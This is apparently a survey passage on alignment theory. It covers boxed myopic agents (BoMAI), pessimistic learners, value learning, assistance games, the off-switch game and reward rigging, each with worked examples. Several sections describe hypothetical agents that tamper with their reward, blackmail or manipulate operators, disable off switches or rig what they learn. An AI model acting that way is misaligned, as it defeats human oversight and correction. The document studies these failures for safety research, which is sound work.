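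The second assumption isn't inevitable either. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it, but he has designed an agent that doesn't. The fourth assumption fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because a test uses up too much of the time it cares about.

The interviewers also asked whether other AI systems could keep such an agent in check. Cohen answered that if those systems are also reward maximisers, the agent can offer them maximal reward forever in return for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument doesn't cover systems that don't seek reward, but the designer doesn't have any of those.

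### An agent with nothing to gain outside the room

A short-sighted agent looks promising because the delivery robot gains by cutting the telephone line only if its discount factor is above 0.8. If it counted only today's reward, it would never spend a whole day cutting the line.

Short-sightedness isn't enough if tampering is quick, though. If cutting the line took a few minutes and reduced the robot's reward from deliveries by 1, it would still earn 9 that day, more than the 8 from the long route. The designer also has to make sure that the agent can't affect its reward by an unwanted path soon enough for the change to count.

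*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines the two requirements in a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. It runs in episodes with a fixed number of steps and always acts to maximise the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

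BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room. By then the rewards for that episode are fixed, so power over the outside world cannot increase them. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious". It may still try to control what happens inside the room.

BoMAI plans with its single most probable world-model, instead of averaging over all of them as AIXI does. It explores by relying on a second person, a mentor, who sometimes takes over for a whole episode. BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that BoMAI's reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. Like AIXI, BoMAI needs far too much computation to be built.

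The sealed room removes the actual benefit of outside power, but BoMAI acts on what it believes, and the problem of the box and the camera arises again. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell. BoMAI might believe that its reward is the number in that cell, and that it could persuade the operator to do something after leaving the room that leads someone to change the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis predicts the past as well as the true one does.

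### A prior that penalises memory

The evidence doesn't separate the two hypotheses, so Cohen and colleagues use the prior to do it. In their model class, each world-model is a program that takes in BoMAI's actions and outputs observations and rewards. During an episode, a program can use only a limited number of memory cells, ℓ. Between episodes it has unlimited memory. Its prior weight is proportional to

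β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

A program that models the sealed room correctly can pause its simulation of the outside world during an episode and update it afterwards, when memory use doesn't count. The program with the tampered memory cell has to work out what the operator will do outside, and what follows from that, before it can output the reward for the current episode, which should take more memory.

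Ten extra cells cut a program's prior weight by a factor of about a thousand when β = 1/2, and by a factor of 10²⁰ when β = 1/100. If two programs predict the same observations, experience never changes their relative weights. This lack of evidence let a false belief in fines persist in the previous section, but here it preserves a true belief over a rival that BoMAI might otherwise have acted on.

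The safety theorem uses the term "benign" for a world-model whose rewards correspond to something that BoMAI can't influence by way of the outside world during the episode. It states that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model. The proof takes four steps:

1. After enough episodes, BoMAI's most probable model predicts almost perfectly what will happen under its own policy.
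2. By assumption, any model that predicts this well but isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
3. If β is small enough, models that need more memory than the true one will probably stop coming out on top. If the true model starts with more than a thousand times their combined weight, the chance that they keep returning to first place forever is below one in a thousand.
4. So the top model eventually predicts well and needs no more memory than the true one, and by step 2 it has to be benign.

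Step 1 requires the true environment to be in the model class, which is about as broad as AIXI's. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. They support it with results from a public leaderboard for reinforcement-learning tasks, where successful agents for larger environments used more memory. This makes it plausible that larger systems generally take more memory to model, but it is weak evidence for the assumption itself. The assumption covers every accurate program in the class, however strange, and one exception that uses little memory could break the proof.

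The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs BoMAI. This assumption is standard in computer science but awkward here, because the proof doesn't cover an agent that damages its own computer early on.

### Before the limit

The theorem's guarantee holds "from some episode onwards", which could mean the tenth episode or the ten-millionth. BoMAI could plan with a dangerous model for any finite number of episodes without contradicting the theorem. This might be acceptable for a fault that people can repair. But if BoMAI gained lasting control over its surroundings in one early episode, its later good behaviour would not undo the damage.

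BoMAI could be dangerous early on because the Space Requirements Assumption covers only models that already predict well. A crude model can be both small and dangerous. For example, a program might predict full reward for the rest of the episode once the door opens. The prior favours this program because it needs hardly any memory, and a BoMAI that believed it would try to get the door open.

Cohen and colleagues say they can offer only informal arguments about this period. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor could demonstrate this many times in the first few episodes. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so it should take much longer to learn enough to make elaborate plans there. By then it should already have learned that such plans earn no reward. This order of events seems likely, but it depends on what the operator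 types and what BoMAI can infer from it.

The designer also can't make the early period safer just by choosing a smaller β. With β = 1/1000, a crude model that needs 100 fewer cells than the true one starts with 10³⁰⁰ times the true model's weight. If every observation is twice as probable under the true model, that model needs about 1,000 observations to reach equal weight. A smaller β penalises memory more heavily, which makes it more probable that BoMAI ends up unambitious, but it also makes BoMAI rely on overly simple models for longer.

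Even after the early period, BoMAI still seeks the operator's reward. If the operator asks for a solution to a problem, BoMAI gets the most reward by giving a convincing one, and whether the solution is correct affects the reward only if the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues consider this a failure that people can work on safely. When a solution turns out to be faulty, the operator can return to BoMAI better informed and ask for the best argument against its next proposal.

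They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, since what happens outside makes no difference to it. They argue that the threat would not be very convincing, because the operator could defeat it by leaving the room and doing nothing. This assumes that the operator recognises the plan, but BoMAI could also get people to carry out harmful instructions unknowingly.

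The sealed room also limits what BoMAI can be used for. A delivery robot, for example, can't do its job in one. BoMAI could suggest tomorrow's route to the operator, but it would avoid disturbing the residents' sleep only if it expected the operator to give a higher reward for that.

### Assuming the worst

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed another remedy in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent keeps a set of hypotheses it considers plausible and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. It can also defer to a mentor.

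The magic box shows why this might help. As before, honest work earns 0.6 a day whichever hypothesis is true, and controlling the camera earns 1 a day if the camera hypothesis is true. Suppose controlling the camera earns 0 if the box hypothesis is true, because the agent neglects the world. An ordinary Bayesian agent weighs these outcomes by their probabilities. A pessimistic one considers only the worst case for each action, which is 0.6 for honest work and 0 for controlling the camera, so it keeps working.

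A pessimistic agent doesn't run the test with the paper either, because in the worst case the box hypothesis is true and the agent loses a day's reward for nothing. It gives no weight to the chance of discovering something better, so it violates Cohen's second assumption.

This protection lasts only while the box hypothesis stays in the plausible set. If a sheet of paper blew in front of the camera, the agent would see its reward follow the paper and drop the hypothesis that had deterred it from tampering. Other hypotheses that predict tampering would go badly might take its place, but the designer would have to make sure that they did.

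Pessimism also makes an agent reluctant to try anything new. The delivery robot's third route gives a reward of either 15 or 5 a day. As long as 5 remains plausible, a pessimistic robot assumes 5 and stays on the short route, even if 15 is very likely. It therefore depends on the mentor for discoveries. If the mentor takes the third route one day and the reward is 15, the robot can take that route from then on.

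BoMAI also learns from a mentor, but its safety comes from the belief that the outside world can't affect the reward it cares about. A pessimistic agent may believe that the whole world matters to its reward, and it avoids actions that could turn out badly under some plausible account of how the world affects that reward. It could in principle work outside a box, but Cohen told Hear This Idea that he had been trying to build a pessimistic learner, that it was tricky, and that something in it wasn't working.

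Caution of this kind covers only outcomes that might lower the reward. In the original example, the robot is certain that the short route gives 10 and the long route 8. The worst case on the short route is therefore 10, so a pessimistic robot disturbs the residents every day. The mentor might take the long route each time to avoid disturbing them, but the robot would only record a reward of 8 and go back to the short route when its turn came. To learn anything else from the mentor's choice, the robot would have to treat that choice as evidence about what the designer wants, and it would need a reason to act on that evidence.

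## What if the prior is about the designer's values themselves?

In "Learning What to Value" (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that would have such a reason, which he called a value learner. It has a prior over utility functions, each a possible account of how good every course of events would be, and it tries to do well according to whichever one is correct rather than to collect reward. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *value learning* describes the agent as similar to AIXI, except that it considers all possible utility functions and weights them by their Bayesian probabilities.

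The post *Value learners & wireheading* explains how such an agent chooses. It looks through every history h that might follow an action a, and picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

where the first sum runs over histories and the second over utility functions U. The agent therefore judges each possible future by the utility functions it would find probable if that future came about.

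Suppose the delivery robot works this way. The deliveries are still worth 10 a day by the short route and 8 by the long one, but disturbing the residents is worth −5 a day to the designer. Let q be the robot's probability that taking the short route disturbs them. The short route then has an expected value of 10 − 5q a day, so the robot takes the long route when q is above 0.4.

This robot has no reason to tamper with the complaints line. The disturbance lowers its utility whether or not anyone complains, so cutting the line would only leave the robot less well informed. At q = 0.5 it takes the long route every day, which is worth 80. If it could get a true answer from the designer before the first trip, it would expect 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 100 = 90, so it would give up as much as 10 to get that answer.

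*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average. A robot with q = 0.3 and no way to learn acts like one that knows each trip carries a penalty of 1.5. For uncertainty about values to affect behavior, the designer therefore needs a prior that covers the possible values and also specifies how observations bear on them.

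### Learning from what the designer does

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that using it to align a robot has two flaws. First, a robot that copied a person's reward function would want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, people who know a robot is watching can do better by teaching it than by acting as if they were alone.

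Their alternative is a game, often called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over it, which both players know. Both players act and see each other's actions. To play optimally, the robot needs only the current state and its current belief about θ.

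In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. The robot could infer from this only that θ is above 0.5, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot concludes that the person likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

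A written reward function can be evidence too. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. No lava appears in the tests, and the reward doesn't mention it. A robot that takes the reward literally may later drive into lava. Their robot asks instead which true rewards would have made this a sensible thing to write, given the tests the engineer had in mind:

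P(true reward w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β × the worth, by w, of the behaviour it produced in the tests) / Z(w)

Here β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the engineer could have written. A reward that penalises lava would have led to the same behaviour in the lava-free tests, so the written reward isn't evidence against the lava-penalising one.

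In the delivery robot's case, this depends heavily on the tests. Suppose the designer chose between a reward that ignores disturbance and one that subtracts 5 for it, and wrote the first. If nobody lived along the short route in the tests, the robot would have taken it under both rewards, so q stays at 0.5. If people did live there, a designer who minded disturbance would have got 5 a day from the written reward and 8 from the other. With β = 1, such a designer writes the first reward about 5% of the time, compared with 88% for a designer who doesn't mind, so q falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. That inference is bad if the designer forgot to check who lived there.

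A robot that knows lava might be terrible may still enter it if the average reward over its beliefs looks acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning, which makes the robot avoid places where the plausible rewards differ. This planning changes the objective and doesn't follow from the posterior alone. *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applies the same basic idea to the reward signal, which its agent uses as evidence about a utility function.

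### AIXI with a utility function

AIXI maximises a sum of rewards, so it can't directly represent most utility functions. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend it to any continuous utility function over histories of actions and percepts, and prove that an optimal policy exists. They are motivated partly by alignment, and want a class of agents that pursue user-specified goals instead of reward.

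The extension exposes a question that the use of rewards had hidden, which is how much a history is worth if it breaks off. The agent has to answer it because some hypotheses in AIXI's prior stop making predictions at some point. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the interaction. If the reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, because the usual formula counts missing rewards as zero. An agent that ignored the chance of ending would value action 2 at 2 and choose it.

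Wyeth and Hutter describe two readings of the missing predictions. One is that they mean death, in which case the designer has to give a utility to every history that ends early. The other is that the agent has no idea what comes next, which calls for a different way of averaging. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for the first reading. The choice could matter a good deal in practice, since the value of an ended history affects how much an agent would give up to avoid being switched off.

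Their result lets a designer give AIXI a utility function but doesn't say which one to give.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a robot that is uncertain about a person's values would let that person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait so the person can switch it off if they choose.

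Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the person knows what they want and stops the robot exactly when U is negative.

The robot waits, and gains 4 over its next-best option. In general, with a rational person, the gain from waiting is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

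The first term is the gain over the robot switching itself off, here 6, and the second is the gain over acting at once, here 4. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

If the robot is certain that U is +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10 and the gain disappears. It then has a reason to bypass the switch if there is any chance that the person will press it by mistake. More generally, let p be its probability of +10 and e the chance that the person makes the wrong choice. Waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 20p − 10, so a robot that leans towards acting waits only if

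e < 1 − p

The robot defers when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where it shouldn't defer: a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Their analysis of fallible humans assumes a bell-shaped belief about U and a particular pattern of mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

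Making an overconfident robot more uncertain can make it safer by making it easier to correct, but a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking about things it could have got right. The resulting loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among.

The robot also stops deferring once it has learned enough. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. At p = 0.6 the robot waits. If it then watches people and p rises to 0.96, it stops waiting, because it would now be wrong only 4% of the time. It may not even need the person in order to learn. At p = 0.6, waiting for this person is worth 5.5, while disabling the switch and finding out the truth by itself, at a loss of 0.3, would be worth 5.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility as a limitation of their model, in which the switch is the only source of information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch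 Game* (2024) cites an entry on the "problem of fully updated deference" in the online encyclopedia Arbital.

If the robot's model is accurate, this gives the person more of what they want. Smitha Milli and colleagues defend that view of the long run in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), arguing that a robot with a perfect model can always do better than a blindly obedient one. But people want an off switch mainly for when the model is wrong, and this robot uses the same model to decide whether to leave the switch alone.

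### When the truth is missing from the prior

Suppose a programming error gives the robot a prior under which the action is worth either +10 or +1, when it is actually worth −10. Under this prior, waiting has no possible benefit. If someone reaches for the switch, the robot can only treat this as a mistake, and no number of attempts will raise the probability of −10 above zero.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios where errors in the robot's family of possible reward functions remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. The argument that uncertainty about reward gives the robot this incentive assumes that the whole prior and the whole family are adequate. Carey prefers systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

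Milder errors also matter. Milli and colleagues studied robots that learn from a person's orders using the wrong features (the aspects of the world that a utility function can depend on). A robot that lacks a relevant feature is less obedient than it should be, and one with irrelevant extra features is more obedient. If the delivery robot's utility functions depend only on parcels and travel time, an order to take the long route looks like an error. If they also include the colour of people's front doors, the robot may conclude that the designer dislikes red doors, and obey. Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards a model that is too complex, because in their analysis a robot with extra features still achieves more than a blindly obedient one.

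They also found a way for a robot to detect that it is missing features it needs to represent human values. A robot that adopts whichever values make the orders so far most probable should nearly always obey the first order it gets. If it would disobey that order, its features are probably inadequate, and it can become more obedient. This check works only if the designer includes it.

### What behaviour can't reveal

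Giving a robot a broad prior and a great deal of data about people isn't enough for it to learn their values, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the robot knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so further observation can teach it nothing. The robot must still split this behaviour into a reward function R, which represents the person's values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions, mistakes included. Any pair with p(R) equal to the observed policy fits the behaviour perfectly, and for every reward function there is a planner that makes such a pair.

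Say the designer sometimes delivers parcels in person and always walks the long way. Here are four explanations:

| What the designer values | How the designer plans |
|---|---|
| Leaving the residents in peace | Well |
| Disturbing the residents | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | Takes the long route whatever the values |
| Taking the long route, for its own sake | Picks whatever is best at the next step |

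All four predict the same walks, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative odds.

A prior that favours simple hypotheses, the usual answer to such problems, favours the wrong ones here. A short program can turn the person's policy into the third or fourth kind of explanation, so these are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. The second is the first with a minus sign in front of both the values and the planning, which adds almost nothing to its length. A realistic account has to include the details of human error, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. If those details make it 20 bits longer than a degenerate explanation, it starts with about a millionth of that explanation's weight.

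The last part of the argument is a conjecture, because Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that realistic accounts are complex without first defining "realistic". Instead, they cite how much people disagree about what is rational and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality. The result also depends on the programming language, as AIXI's prior does, but a designer would already have to know the right explanation to pick a language that favours it.

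People infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A designer has to build some of these into the robot's prior. Asking people what they value doesn't solve the problem, because the robot still needs to know how far to trust their answers, which change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

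A smaller version of the problem arises even when the robot knows that the person plans well. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a robot that assumes the person acts as if alone and has one of two possible goals. If every action that is best for the true goal is also best for the other, seeing one such action can't make the robot certain of the true goal, however rational the person is. For example, a designer who cares about the residents has one best route, the long one, while a designer who is indifferent between the routes has two. If the robot starts with even odds, seeing the designer take the long route once raises the probability that the designer cares about the residents only to 2/3. If both goals had the same best actions, the probability wouldn't change. The paper connects this limit with incorrigibility, and in its solution people choose actions that teach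 the robot their goal, and the robot interprets those actions as teaching.

The delivery robot may never get any evidence about q, because its trips go equally smoothly whether or not they disturb anyone. With q = 0.3 it takes the short route every day, and if the disturbance is real, the designer gets 5 a day instead of 8. With q = 0.6 it takes the long route every day, and if there is no disturbance, the designer loses 2 a day. In neither case does the robot find out whether the disturbance is real. A single trip could correct a false belief in fines, but a belief about values that nothing tests will last, whether the designer got it right or wrong.

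Complaints could change q only if the prior connects them to disturbance. If the robot expects a complaint on half the days when it disturbs people and on a tenth of the days when it doesn't, one complaint raises q from 0.3 to 0.68, and the robot changes its route. If it thinks residents complain equally often either way, q stays at 0.3 no matter how many complaints it receives.

### When the agent can choose what it learns

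A rule for learning values can also go wrong by giving the agent a say in what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child takes the first answer as final. Becoming a banker is easy and would bring a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, while becoming a doctor would bring only 1 if medicine is. Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on the child's prior about the parents:

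- **The parents agree**, and the child doesn't know which career they favour. Asking either one reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning *uninfluenceable*.
- **Each parent independently favours either career with probability one half.** The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, so the learning is *unriggable*. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still decides the answer.
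- **The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor"**, and the child knows it. The child can pick a career by picking a parent, so the learning is *riggable*.

Learning is unriggable if no policy changes the reward function that the agent expects, on average, to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if a fixed rule links each possible world to the right values, so the agent learns its values only by learning which world it is in. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, because a Bayesian can't expect evidence to push its beliefs in a particular direction.

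Riggable learning can make an agent act against every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that leads to a total reward of 9, while asking the father leads to 1. Yet asking the mother is worse by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes this kind of sacrifice if its learning is unriggable, and that any riggable process will lead to one after some relabelling of its reward functions.

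One experiment used Q-learners on a small grid with a parent on either side of the agent, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south, representing two careers. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that hasn't asked a parent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. In the first test, both parents were certain to say "doctor". The agent avoided them and went straight for the money, which it valued at 4.9. By the parents' standard it earned −0.1, but it would have earned 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope. In the second test, the parents' answers were independent and the mother's answer was the correct one. The agent asked the father because he was nearer. It valued this plan at 5.2, but the true average was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked the mother.

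Dewey's formula allows all of this, because P(U | h) can be any rule that maps histories to utility functions. To prevent rigging, the designer has to derive the rule from a single joint prior over worlds and values, one that specifies what each answer would show about those values in each world.

Armstrong and colleagues also offer a repair that works for any learning rule. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. It can then write a reward in the envelope itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by doing this, because it learns nothing about what would otherwise have been in the envelope. The designer still has to define such an instruction precisely enough for the agent to follow it. A learning process that people can modify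 while it runs will also almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants uninfluenceable learning has to settle a great deal in advance, which makes it hard to fix mistakes later.

### Aiming for correctability first

Wyeth argues that because values are hard to settle in advance, we should aim for something else. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* criticises assistance games for treating the human as a basic part of the model. A real robot would hear from its designer through a terminal or some other built-in channel, and Wyeth considers the biggest open problem of this approach to be the question "what is the utility function of a terminal embedded in the world?" To serve the values behind the messages it receives, the delivery robot needs a prior that distinguishes the designer from a clerk, an intruder or the robot's own arm at the keyboard.

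In a reply below the post, Wyeth adds that results about AIXI will, at best, hold for real systems only in the limit. Guarantees might carry over if they still hold despite errors of a constant factor, but such errors would probably be enough to spoil value alignment. For example, if the delivery robot's q should be 0.3 and an error doubles the odds, q becomes 0.46 and the robot takes the other route. If no evidence bears on q, the robot can never correct the error by learning.

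Wyeth is therefore sceptical of aiming directly at value alignment and would start with corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Such a system would avoid doing too much damage while it repeatedly asked people to clarify its goals, and so might approach a person's values step by step. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go further and would give a model the overriding objective of empowering designated people to guide, correct and control it. Nayebi (2026) also presents corrigibility as an alternative to encoding all of human morality, and restates five requirements from earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues, the first of which is that the agent willingly shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.

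This target depends less on the prior, since the designer doesn't need to know in advance how much the residents' peace is worth. It is still not easy to achieve. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, when Soares and colleagues tried in 2015 to add a shutdown button to an agent with a given utility function, the best they could get was an agent indifferent between disabling the button and switching itself off. Wyeth's version also needs the system to recognise damage and to know when to ask, both of which depend on its beliefs about what people care about. A robot with q = 0.01 would see little reason to ask about the short route. Its designer could still correct it, but only after hearing about the residents from someone else.

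## What has happened when moral priors and moral rewards were put into trained systems?

Most of the agents in the preceding sections are theoretical, but researchers have also tried to put moral priors and moral rewards into trained systems. They used "prior" loosely, for either a second reward or a fixed bias on the agent's choice of action, neither of which is a belief that evidence can revise.

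### Rewarding an agent for acting like people

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start with an agent that robs a pharmacy because it is rewarded only for getting the drug. A designer can't write a reward for every ethical situation, so Wu and Lin propose using records of ordinary people doing unrelated tasks. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to do.

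Their method, ethics shaping, first estimates from the records how likely people are to take each action in each state. It then compares this with the agent's own probabilities:

- If the agent is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take, it gets a penalty for that action.
- If the agent is less likely than people to take an action that people nearly always take, it gets a bonus for that action.
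- In every other case, the reward stays as it was.

The size of the penalty or bonus depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose there are two actions, and people take the bad one 5% of the time. If the agent takes it half the time, the divergence is 0.83. If the agent takes it 10% of the time, the divergence is only 0.02, so most of the pressure disappears before the agent behaves as well as people do.

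This is a second reward, and the agent has no belief about what is right. The added reward isn't potential-based, so it can change which behaviour is best. Wu and Lin intend this because they assume the original reward leaves something out.

In their first experiment, a robot crosses a 10 × 10 room to fetch some milk. It gets 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. The room also contains sixteen babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts a crying baby but hurts a quiet one, and neither affects the task's reward. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones, and took about as long to learn the way to the milk as it did without shaping. It had many ways to do both, because 48,620 routes reach the milk in the minimum of 18 steps.

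The robot comforted more babies than the simulated people whose behaviour it learned from. The simulated people wandered at random and comforted a baby only if they were next to one, whereas the robot planned a route past several. But the robot's state consisted only of its own coordinates, so it had learned which squares to visit and which to avoid. If someone had moved a quiet baby after training, the robot could have walked over it.

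Two driving simulations gave similar results. In the first, the car hit far fewer injured cats, with no significant change in collisions with other cars. In the second, it picked up more of the confused elderly people on the road and earned slightly less of its original reward, because it had to change lanes to reach them.

All the "human" data in these experiments was synthetic. In the milk experiment, for example, Wu and Lin generated random walks that obeyed the rules about babies 95% of the time. The experiments show that ethics shaping can pass on rules in the data, but they don't test whether records of real people contain such rules.

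Real records could mislead the method, because it detects unusual actions rather than wrong ones. Its formula for estimating what people do assumes that each state has only one best action. At the confidence setting Wu and Lin used, each extra record of one action multiplies the odds in favour of that action over another by 19. If six people walk the short route from the delivery depot and four walk the long one, the formula puts the odds at 19², or 361 to 1, in favour of the short route. The method would then penalise the delivery robot for taking the long route, although four people in ten had taken it, perhaps to avoid disturbing the residents.

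### Learning norms from a comic strip

Children's stories are another source of norms, and many of them teach good behaviour. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each character's name labels the behaviour as good or bad. They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and trained classifiers on half the sentences to tell which character each one described.

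The best classifier, built on the language model BERT, correctly labeled 90.8% of the other half. Twenty people agreed with the strip's labels 81.8% of the time. On other kinds of story, without further training, the best accuracy was 74.1% for events from *Plotto*, a 1920s book of plots for writers, and 73.1% for summaries of science fiction.

The first of these results is weaker than it looks. The precision and recall figures in the paper imply that about three quarters of the *Plotto* events had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have done just as well. On the science fiction, such a program would have scored about 63%. Some training on the new stories raised the best accuracies to 83.8% and 87.4%. But Frazier and colleagues had thrown out the events their labellers disagreed on, leaving 555 of 900 from *Plotto* and 445 of 800 from the science fiction. For *Plotto*,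 they had also asked the labellers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising, which again is different from whether it is wrong.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used such a classifier to steer agents in text-based games. (They give its accuracy on the two other kinds of story as 83% and 85%, higher than the 2019 paper does.) Crowd workers wrote three descriptions of each possible action, and the classifier gave each description a score for being normative, meaning in line with social norms, and another for being non-normative. The researchers tried three ways of using the scores:

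- **GG-pos** multiplies the task's reward by the normative score.
- **GG-mix** multiplies the task's reward by the normative score minus the non-normative score.
- **GG-shaped** leaves the reward alone. It multiplies the agent's preference for each action by the difference between the scores just before the agent chooses.

GG-pos and GG-mix change the reward, and GG-shaped biases the agent's actions. The classifier is called a "normative prior" in all three, but it stays fixed while the agent learns from experience in the game.

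In Superhero World, one of three games, the agent has to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way is to beat up an informant and shoot the robbers. An agent trained only on the task's reward learned to prefer this approach. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always stopped the robbery peacefully, and GG-shaped did so more often than not. All of them earned the full reward.

In Clerk World, the agent stamps forms in a post office, and each time it helps a customer, it loses the chance of a reward for one of the forms. GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the extra reward was too small to make up for the loss. A simpler reason, based on their formulas, may be that helping a customer earns no task reward, so multiplying that reward by any score still gives zero. GG-shaped did help customers, and scored about 40% of the highest task score.

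In the third game, Playground World, the agent gets ready for a sports match. About 40% of the actions GG-pos and GG-shaped took were normative. But the paper defines a normative action as any action that the task doesn't need and that doesn't make it fail, so making fun of teammates would also count.

The classifier's own scores make the results harder to interpret. Here are some of the averages over the three descriptions of each action:

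| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Get robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

By these scores, shooting the robbers is slightly better than getting them to surrender, and walking south is worse than either. GG-mix's behaviour in Superhero World also depended on how the descriptions were worded. With one of the three sets of descriptions, it used both violent and peaceful methods, and with the other two it strongly preferred peaceful ones. So the agents did change their behaviour, but it's doubtful that this was because the classifier could recognise good conduct.

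Another problem with GG-shaped, at least as the paper prints its formula, is that it can make the agent more likely to do what the classifier disapproves of. This can happen when the agent's preference for an action is negative. If the preference is −2 and the classifier approves by a margin of 1, it stays at −2, but if the classifier disapproves by the same margin, it becomes +2.

### A proposal for ethical priors, and a reply

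*Embedding Ethical Priors into AI Systems*, a 2023 forum post, proposes giving a system moral priors, such as "human life has value", and letting experience refine them. It likens these priors to people's moral intuitions, but reports no experiments.

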